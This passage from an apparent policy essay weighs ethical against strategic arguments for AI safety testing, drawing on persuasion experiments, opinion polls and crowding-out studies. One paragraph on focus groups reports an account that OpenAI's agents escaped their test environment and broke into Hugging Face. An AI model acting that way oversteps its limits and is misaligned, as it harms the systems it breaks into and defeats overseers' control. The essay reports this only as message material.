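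The researchers attribute the result to anticipated guilt. Managers who hear that ignoring an issue would betray their company's values expect to feel guilty if they ignore it, so they give it resources. Rice Business, the magazine of the university where Sonenshein now teaches, reports his advice to listen to what a company tells itself and others about its values and then echo it.

An engineer at Anthropic could easily follow this advice by asking whether releasing an untested model fits the company's legal purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. At other companies, the official values may favour a quick launch. Ali and colleagues mention two such slogans, Meta's "move fast" and Amazon's "bias for action".

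Sonenshein's earlier work suggests a reason why the survey results are weaker evidence than they look. Employees may save moral language for managers who already care, and those managers would say yes more often whatever language they heard. Mayer and colleagues also ran an experiment, which avoids this problem because the researchers decide which argument each person gets. This makes their conclusion more credible than it would be with surveys alone.

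The conclusion may not apply to AI safety. Giving an employee some time to work on an environmental project costs a company little and may please customers and staff, whereas the hypothetical four-week delay would cost $400 million. A manager might approve the project to avoid feeling guilty but refuse to spend $400 million for the same reason. Managers may also feel guilty more readily about visible poverty than about an accident that will probably never happen.

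These studies do give the engineers a reason to try the moral argument. The engineers would lose little by mentioning the strangers along with the hospital contract, unless one reason weakens the other.

### What made state legislators click

The political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested messages about AI on working politicians by emailing more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in partnership with an AI think tank (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). They had registered their study plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

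The experiment took place in late 2021 (Schiff and Schiff, 2024). Each office received one of six emails at random. The emails contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and each kind came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Every email invited the legislator to an online seminar that December.

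The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, seminar registrations and attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent compared with the background email, and stories raised it by 34 percent. These increases are relative, so if, hypothetically, 10 percent of offices had responded to the background email, 13.4 percent would have responded to a story. The difference between stories and expert information was too small to show that either worked better.

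Legislators in both parties engaged with the emails that made ethical arguments as much as with those that made economic ones. This result doesn't support the common assumption that politicians will listen only to arguments about competitiveness. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, as did states with less experience of AI policy.

Because Schiff and Schiff assigned the emails at random, they can say that the emails caused the difference in engagement. But a legislator who opens a fact sheet won't necessarily support a bill, and one who clicks on a story about China may want to regulate AI, subsidise it or just learn more about it. The email about competition also didn't argue that safety would help the United States win, as the engineers do when they talk to the minister. The experiment showed that both rivalry and injustice attract legislators' attention.

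Raising people's concern may not raise their support for policy. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change or an AI-written letter presented as coming from someone living in the future. For some parents, the letter appeared to come from their own child. Both kinds of letter made parents more concerned for future generations than the report did, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or donations to an environmental charity.

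Researchers can measure legislators' support more directly. In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Adam Zelizer described an experiment in which he briefed state legislators on pending bills. The briefings made them more likely to cosponsor the bills, and the effect spread to colleagues who shared their offices. Cosponsoring is a public act that voters and lobbyists can hold against a politician, so it is better evidence of persuasion than a click. A similar experiment on an AI safety bill could compare a briefing about possible victims with one about national strength.

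The results might also differ by party more than they did in 2021. Schiff and Schiff ran their experiment a year before ChatGPT appeared, when few legislators had taken a position on AI. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff use a survey of 129 state legislators and four case studies to study how AI has since become partisan. They trace the division to competing definitions of the problem that AI policy is meant to solve. A legislator may now take "AI ethics" or "beating China" as a sign of the speaker's side.

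### What the public chooses

Voters can put pressure on legislators who find an argument unpersuasive, so public opinion also matters to advocates. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. These features varied independently, a design called a conjoint experiment, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

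People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for those that put innovation first. This difference was about four times as large as the effect of either of the proposals' other two features. It was largest in Britain, Germany and the United States, smaller in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. Left-right ideology made no difference to the preference for safety.

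People with high incomes, a lot of education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. Company directors and government ministers mostly belong to this group. An argument that persuades people in an opinion poll may therefore meet more resistance from the people who decide whether to delay a model.

Lundgren and Tallberg tested what people want from a rule but did not test which reasons persuade them. Someone who chose a safety-first proposal could have been thinking about her own job, people in other countries or her country's strength.

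Simple polls about China can seem to conflict because people's answers depend on whether they have to give anything up. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans surveyed that spring rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The same share rated how concerned they would be if China led at 6 or higher. People more familiar with AI valued American leadership more highly but were no more worried about China, which RAND took as a sign that they saw AI mainly as an opportunity.

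RAND didn't ask people to choose between leadership and safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when an April 2026 poll forced the choice, most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. Rachyl Jones's Semafor article *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) describes a poll for a coalition of artists' groups, which have a stake in such rules. It also found more support for rules on AI than for staying ahead of China. The results of the three polls are compatible, as most Americans want their country to lead, and many would accept some risk to that lead in return for safety.

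That makes the national-interest argument for safety less necessary with the public than the people who use it often assume. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an American policy group, gives some evidence on whether the argument helps at all. The institute polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and asked about federal oversight of AI in eight different ways. The highest support was 78 percent. Mandatory safety testing before release got 71 percent, and national-security testing by the federal government got 59 percent, the lowest of the eight.

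| Measure | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |
| National-security testing by government | 56% | 65% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | 65% | 71% |
| Export controls on AI to adversaries | 61% | 72% |
| Government-led safety standards | 67% | 61% |
| Coordination with allies on standards | 55% | 49% |

Republicans supported measures that mention security or adversaries more than Democrats did, so this language may suit a Republican audience. Yet even Republicans supported plain safety testing slightly more than national-security testing. The comparison is rough because the questions differed in both the measure and the reason given for it, and the poll included only about 340 Republicans. A better test would describe the same four weeks of testing to everyone and randomly vary the reason.

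The AI Policy Institute also found that support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative. When voters had to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban. That fell to 38 percent when the alternative was to allow them with safety requirements and other protections. Similarly, an engineer who asks for a four-week delay may be more likely to get it if the directors expect a demand for six months than if they expect to release the model tomorrow.

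### Warnings, incidents and China

Focus groups are less representative than polls, but they can show where an argument loses people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the consultancy held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a message, so researchers can see which parts they like.

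In July, Engagious tested the message that people should worry about catastrophic AI risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Future dangers that the July groups had dismissed as speculation seemed plausible to the August participants.

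Both messages warned that AI could do terrible harm, but Engagious had changed the evidence. If its interpretation is right, conservatives in July needed a reason to believe a catastrophe could happen, not a commercial or national-interest reason to care about one. The engineers might therefore do better to show the directors a fault they have already found than to describe a hypothetical one in more businesslike terms.

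The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, and the views they expressed in a group may not last until an election.

In July, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, incident reports and an emergency off switch. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific rules like these than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. So advocates may be able to build support for government testing without first convincing people that AI could cause extinction.

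Fear of China can make people more or less willing to compete, depending on which part of the rivalry they are told about. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) reports an experiment that gave Americans different messages about an AI arms race. Most had little effect, but one made people more likely to see military investment and cooperation with China as incompatible, and reduced by 27 percent their agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

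Conservatives in the 2026 groups worried more than liberals that China would obtain advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some of the conservative men also made the lobbyist's objection that American rules would do nothing to restrain China. But most of those who raised it wanted a binding international agreement rather than giving up on rules.

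## Do strategic reasons push out ethical ones?

An engineer who tells the directors about both the danger to strangers and the hospital contract gives them two reasons for the same four weeks of testing. Logically, neither reason cancels the other. Mentioning the contract doesn't make an untested model any less dangerous to strangers, so the company still owes them the test. If the ethical reason then carries less weight, the cause must lie in the people who heard the arguments or in the institution they work for.

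Economists have argued about this since 1970, when Richard Titmuss claimed that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty and makes them less willing to give. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) recounts that Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow replied on the assumption that the effect of a payment adds to the effect of altruism, so that a higher price for blood brings in more of it. Titmuss could accept that money and altruism are logically compatible reasons to give, because his claim was about how donors react to money.

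### Four ways it could happen

The directors may come to see the test as a business decision. They would then have to ask every quarter whether testing still pays, when they could have settled once what the company owes to strangers. A director may still believe that harming strangers is wrong but stop thinking of the test in those terms.

People who care about the strangers may also leave or stop speaking up. An engineer who joined the company to protect the public may resign if she hears testing defended only as a way to win contracts. Or she may learn to leave the strangers out of her memos, as the employee called Kate did with the word "fairness". Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, describe another reason why such people might do less. People do good partly for their reputation or self-respect, and rewards create doubt about why they did it. Once everyone knows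 that safety wins contracts, an engineer gets less credit for insisting on it.

Budgets and targets can have the same effect without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the directors approve the test because of the hospital contract. The finance department will then judge the test by the contracts it brings in. It will keep funding a check for wrong drug doses because hospitals ask for it, but will see a check for a rare catastrophe as waste because no customer requests one.

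Governments can also drop ethical reasons from official texts, which leaves later officials unable to cite them. For example, after Britain renamed its AI institute, the mission statement no longer mentioned humanity, so an official defending a test that mainly protects foreigners must look elsewhere for a justification. By contrast, a campaigner can still cite the ethical aims in the EU's AI Act even if ministers decide the law is bad for business.

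Most of the relevant experiments study how people see a decision, which researchers can change in an afternoon. Researchers can't easily track how a company's budget or a government's mission statement gradually changes over ten years.

### Fines at a day-care centre

The best-known experiment, reported in *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), took place at 10 private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., but some parents came late and a teacher had to wait with their children. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels per child (about $2.70) for parents who were at least 10 minutes late. The other four changed nothing. After 12 weeks the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers counted for another four weeks.

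| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled after the fine was introduced and stayed high after it was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini's moral explanation is that parents may have seen the waiting teacher as generous and felt they shouldn't take advantage of her. The fine made her waiting a service with a price, and people don't feel guilty about buying as much of a service as they want.

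Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which parents' moral attitudes don't change. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who were late, so parents may have feared something worse than a fine, such as losing their child's place. They learned from the announcement that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. They still knew this after the fine was removed, which easily explains the last row of the table. The moral explanation also requires assuming that people who have once bought something keep treating it as a commodity. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not rule out either explanation.

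They did find some support for the moral one in another experiment. They paid everyone 60 shekels to take part and gave them 50 IQ test questions. Three groups could earn an extra 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer, while a fourth heard nothing about extra money. The group offered 0.10 shekels scored lowest, even below the group with no bonus. Mentioning such a small payment seems to have made people treat the test as a badly paid job rather than a favour to the researchers.

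In a passage that Econlib reproduces, the economist Ariel Rubinstein uses the day-care result to illustrate how behavioural economists welcome "intuitive and 'sexy' results" without enough criticism. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres with some changes he had suggested, and this time recorded each family's delays. Lateness again rose with the fine and did not fall when the fine ended.

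Lateness rose most among families that had often been late before the fine. This counts slightly against the moral explanation, because the punctual parents presumably had the strongest scruples to lose, though the often-late parents may have had more use for the extra time. The follow-up exists only as a rough draft and apparently was never published in a journal, according to a comment quoted in *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on a statistics blog.

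Other researchers later asked people about a similar day-care scenario in an online survey and got the opposite result. Respondents said they would be late less often if there was a fine, and returned to their earlier answers once the fine was removed. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked about fines for misreporting income tax, and very little sign that fines weakened social motives. Answers about a hypothetical child are weaker evidence than the behavior of real parents, but the survey is a good reason not to assume that small fines usually backfire.

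### Paying people to accept nuclear waste

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee tested Titmuss's idea on a decision with much higher stakes by asking Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste* (2013) recounts that about half said yes, even though most people thought such a site might be dangerous and would lower the value of their homes. The researchers then asked whether people would accept the site in return for a yearly payment.

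Fewer residents agreed when an offer of payment gave them a second reason to, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). Acceptance fell from 50.8 percent to 24.6 percent in a survey of 305 residents, and from 41.0 to 27.4 percent in another survey of 206. The size of the payment made no difference.

These were answers to a hypothetical question, and people were offered money only after they had already considered the site once. Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines*, avoided this order problem by randomly assigning people to different offers. They asked 6,568 German households how they would vote in an imaginary referendum on a power line near their home. One group was told nothing about compensation. A second was told that each household would receive €100, €250 or €500 a year, and a third that the community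 would receive the same amount per household and have to spend it on nature conservation.

Without compensation, 66.8 percent voted for the power line, compared with 62.6 percent when there were payments to households. Payments to the community made no clear difference. Household payments reduced support, as in Switzerland, but by far less. The drop was statistically clear only for the two lower amounts, and it disappeared when the researchers left out city residents.

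Simora and colleagues also asked people why they had voted against the power line despite being offered money. Only 10 percent said the amount was too low, but 37 percent took the offer as a sign that the line would have bad effects. That was a reasonable conclusion to draw from the offer, and the people who drew it hadn't necessarily lost any sense of duty.

The economists' model, adapted from Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, makes the disagreement between Titmuss and his critics precise. A resident chooses a level of support for the project, *s*, that maximises:

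p(s) × (b − e + r) + m(s, r) − c(s)

Here p is the probability that the project goes ahead, b is the resident's benefit from it, e is the harm it does him, r is the payment, c is the effort of supporting the project, and m is the moral satisfaction he gets from supporting it. A larger payment makes success worth more to him, which always increases his support. It may also change how much moral satisfaction he gets from giving a little more support. Solow and Arrow in effect assumed that this second effect was zero. If Titmuss was right, it is negative, and support falls when it is larger than the first effect.

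In the model, a payment that reduces moral satisfaction only slightly still raises support, even though it weakens the moral motive. A vote for the four-week test therefore can't show that the talk about contracts hadn't weakened the directors' concern for strangers, because any weakening would become visible only once the contracts were gone.

### Price or penalty

*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) found this kind of hidden damage in a laboratory experiment that paid people in advance to do a tedious task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money, but a partner then had to do extra work. One group could break it for free, a second had to pay their partner a small fine, and a third had to pay a fine in proportion to the extra work. On average, people did the same amount of the task in all three groups, so the fines appeared to have no effect.

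But the researchers had also measured how much each person cared about other people's gains. Those who cared a lot did less when there was a fine, and those who cared mainly about themselves did more, so the two changes cancelled out.

In a fourth version, the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, so nobody could regard it as compensation for the extra work. People who cared about others kept the agreement more often than they did without a fine. The fine had strengthened their moral motive, apparently because it marked breaking the agreement as wrong rather than as something they could pay to do.

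In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments and found that incentives often weakened altruism, ethical norms and the wish to serve the public, and less commonly strengthened them. An incentive may suggest that selfish behaviour is appropriate, or make people who dislike being controlled feel less free. Over time it may also change what people learn to want. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes conclude that well-designed fines and subsidies can keep the damage small and may even make financial incentives and moral motives reinforce each other.

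In AI, this research applies most directly to the taxes, fines and liability rules that a government might use to make safety profitable. A developer that faces a small fixed fine for releasing an untested model may treat it as the price of a four-week head start. The Haifa parents may have reasoned the same way about their 10-shekel fine. A government could reduce that risk by setting the fine high and stating plainly that skipping the test is an offence, though nobody has shown that companies respond to such signals as individuals do.

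### From payments to arguments

The engineer's argument to the directors differs from a payment in two ways. A payment changes what people will receive, but the hospital contract is available whether or not she mentions it. A payment also reveals something about the person who offers it, as the German householders noticed. Mentioning the contract reveals less about the engineer, although a director might wonder why she didn't begin with the danger to strangers if she thought it was serious.

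The experiments on fines and compensation are therefore indirect evidence about framing. A more direct test would change only the reason given for a measure and keep the measure and its benefits the same. Georgeac and Rattan (2022), in *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires*, did this with companies' statements about why they want a diverse workforce. A company makes what they call the business case when it says diversity improves performance, and the fairness case when it says diversity is simply the right thing to do. Among the 500 largest American companies, they found the business case far more common.

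They then ran five online experiments with people from groups that many employers are trying to recruit, including gay and transgender professionals, women looking for technical jobs, and Black students. Each participant read a statement from a fictional company, then said how much they would feel they belonged there and how much they would want the job. According to Carrier Management (2022), people who read the business case generally expected to belong less and were less interested in joining. They worried that the company would judge them and their work by their social identity. Smith School of Business' *The problem with how we talk about diversity* reports that the 480 Black students in one experiment also expected more rejection after reading the business case.

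The fairness case also made women in technical fields feel more threatened than a statement with no justification did, according to a passage quoted in The College Fix's *The business case for diversity turns off minorities, London Business School finds*. The effect was smaller than with the business case, but it suggests that part of the problem is justifying diversity at all, perhaps because people wonder who objected when a company explains why it wants them.

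Georgeac and Rattan measured how possible recruits reacted to the business case, not whether managers who use it come to care less about fairness. Their results fit the worry that people who care will stay away, but provide little evidence about budgets or how directors see a decision. The comparison with AI is also loose. These recruits read that their own presence was useful to the company, which many people would find insulting. A safety researcher may instead be delighted to read that customers pay for safety, because it means her work is useful.

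When a company's performance falls, people who believe in the business case for diversity are more likely to conclude that its diversity programmes don't work and to support ending them, according to Glyphy's *Why the ‘business case’ for diversity isn’t working*. The article is an unsigned web page and a weak source. The finding also doesn't show that these people ever had an ethical reason to lose, since one would expect the same reaction from anyone who accepted a measure only because it was profitable.

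### The case for strategic reasons

People who promote AI safety as a competitive advantage can accept that strategic reasons sometimes push out ethical ones and still think the argument is worth making. Their strongest point is that many listeners have no ethical motive to push out. In laboratory experiments, fines made self-interested people do more.

Whether it is worth adding a strategic argument to an ethical one depends on the audience. Suppose a safety test needs five votes from a board of nine, and three directors care enough about strangers to vote for it. If the engineers make only the ethical argument, the test is voted down. If they also mention the contract and win four more votes, it passes with seven. When customers lose interest a year later, those four directors withdraw their support and the test ends. Even if the talk of contracts has also made one of the original three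 forget about the strangers, the engineers have gained a year of testing and lost nothing, because three votes would never have been enough.

Now suppose that six of the nine directors care about strangers. Their votes would be enough to approve the test without any mention of customers. The engineers mention customers anyway, and all nine vote in favour. But two of the six gradually come to regard the test as a sales cost. When the customers lose interest, only four directors still support the test, and it ends. The original six would have kept it if the engineers hadn't made the commercial argument.

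Strategic arguments are therefore least risky with listeners who are indifferent to ethics and most risky with those who already agree. Yet employees who want to sound reasonable may use the same business language with everyone. Polls on AI suggest that most American voters already put safety ahead of beating China, so a campaign that talks to them only about national strength makes a mistake similar to the one the engineers made with the second board. A minister who cares about little except the national lead is more like the indifferent directors.

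A listener who accepts a commercial argument may not act on it. In *Ideology and the Micro-foundations of CSR* (2017), Sebastian Hafenbrädl and Daniel Waeger studied executives who believe that social responsibility is profitable. They traced this belief partly to a general faith that markets are fair, and found that executives who believed responsibility was profitable did not reliably do more for it. They argue that people who think markets are fair are also less troubled by the wrongs that responsible companies try to correct. On this account, faith in markets contributes to both the belief in profit and the weaker moral concern, so the strategic reason hasn't pushed out the ethical one. The study still suggests that a director who readily agrees that safety is profitable may be a less useful ally than he seems.

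A safety practice can outlive the reason a company adopted it. To win the hospital contract, the company must hire testers, write software and add four weeks to its release schedule. If the hospitals later lose interest, somebody has to propose cutting the test and take the blame if the next model hurts people. In Haifa, a bad habit outlasted the fine that seems to have caused it, and a good habit might also outlast its cause. Directors who read test results every few months may also begin to worry about the people described in them. But inertia protects cheap practices better than expensive ones, because at every release the company will discuss whether to run another $400 million test.

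Defenders of strategic reasons can also point to agreements between states. American and Chinese officials may never agree on what a government owes to foreigners or to its own critics, but they can still cooperate where their interests overlap, as they did when they agreed on a channel for AI incidents. If they had to agree on an ethical reason first, their talks might never begin. Each government can still give its own citizens whatever ethical reasons they find convincing, so a strategic agreement abroad need not displace those reasons at home.

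Some forms of displacement are also easy to prevent. The engineers can argue mainly from the contract and still have the strangers mentioned in the minutes, so that a later employee can cite them. A legislature can list protecting the public among a law's aims even if most members voted for it because of competitiveness. Adding such a sentence takes almost no effort, though it can't force anyone to care.

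### How to test it on AI safety

None of these experiments concerned AI safety. The studies of AI messages described earlier recorded which emails legislators opened or which policies voters preferred, not whether listeners became more or less concerned about victims. A direct test would also have to distinguish people who have lost their ethical concern from people who just don't voice it. For example, directors whose minutes mention only customers may have stopped caring about strangers, or they may care as much as before but think customers are the proper thing to mention.

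Researchers could separate the two by removing the strategic reason. They would recruit managers at technology companies and ask each to vote, as a director, on whether to delay a model for four weeks of testing. Some managers, chosen at random, would hear only about the strangers, and the rest would also hear about the hospital contract. Each would write a short justification for their vote. The researchers would then announce that customers no longer care about testing and ask everyone to vote again.

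With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Group | Justification mentions strangers | Vote to keep the test after customers lose interest |
|---|---|---|
| Heard about strangers only | 70% | 60% |
| Heard both reasons, and the contract only made them quieter about ethics | 30% | 60% |
| Heard both reasons, and the contract displaced the ethical one | 30% | 40% |

The justifications look identical in the last two rows, so a researcher would need to see the second vote as well as the documents to tell silence from displacement.

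A lower second vote could have another cause, because people may turn against a proposal when any argument for it collapses. To check for this, a third group would hear about the strangers and a second ethical reason, such as a promise to a charity, and then learn that the charity had released the company from its promise. If support fell as far in that group as in the group that lost the contract, the drop would not be due to the reason being commercial. A fourth group would hear only about the contract, and a fifth would hear no argument at all. If managers in the fourth group kept the test less often after learning the contract was lost than those in the fifth, the commercial argument would have weakened a concern they already had.

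Voting to keep the test should also reduce the managers' own bonus from the experiment, so that those who merely want to look responsible are more likely to drop it. The researchers would need to repeat the second vote with some of the managers after several months, since managers are unlikely to stop caring about strangers within a single afternoon.

The same design can't show what happens to budgets and laws. To study those, researchers would have to find safety measures based on a strategic reason that later failed, and compare those whose founding texts also included an ethical reason with those whose texts didn't. If the measures with an ethical reason lasted longer, that reason might have protected them. But governments may include ethical reasons mainly in measures that already have strong public support, so researchers would need to compare measures that were about equally popular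 when they began.
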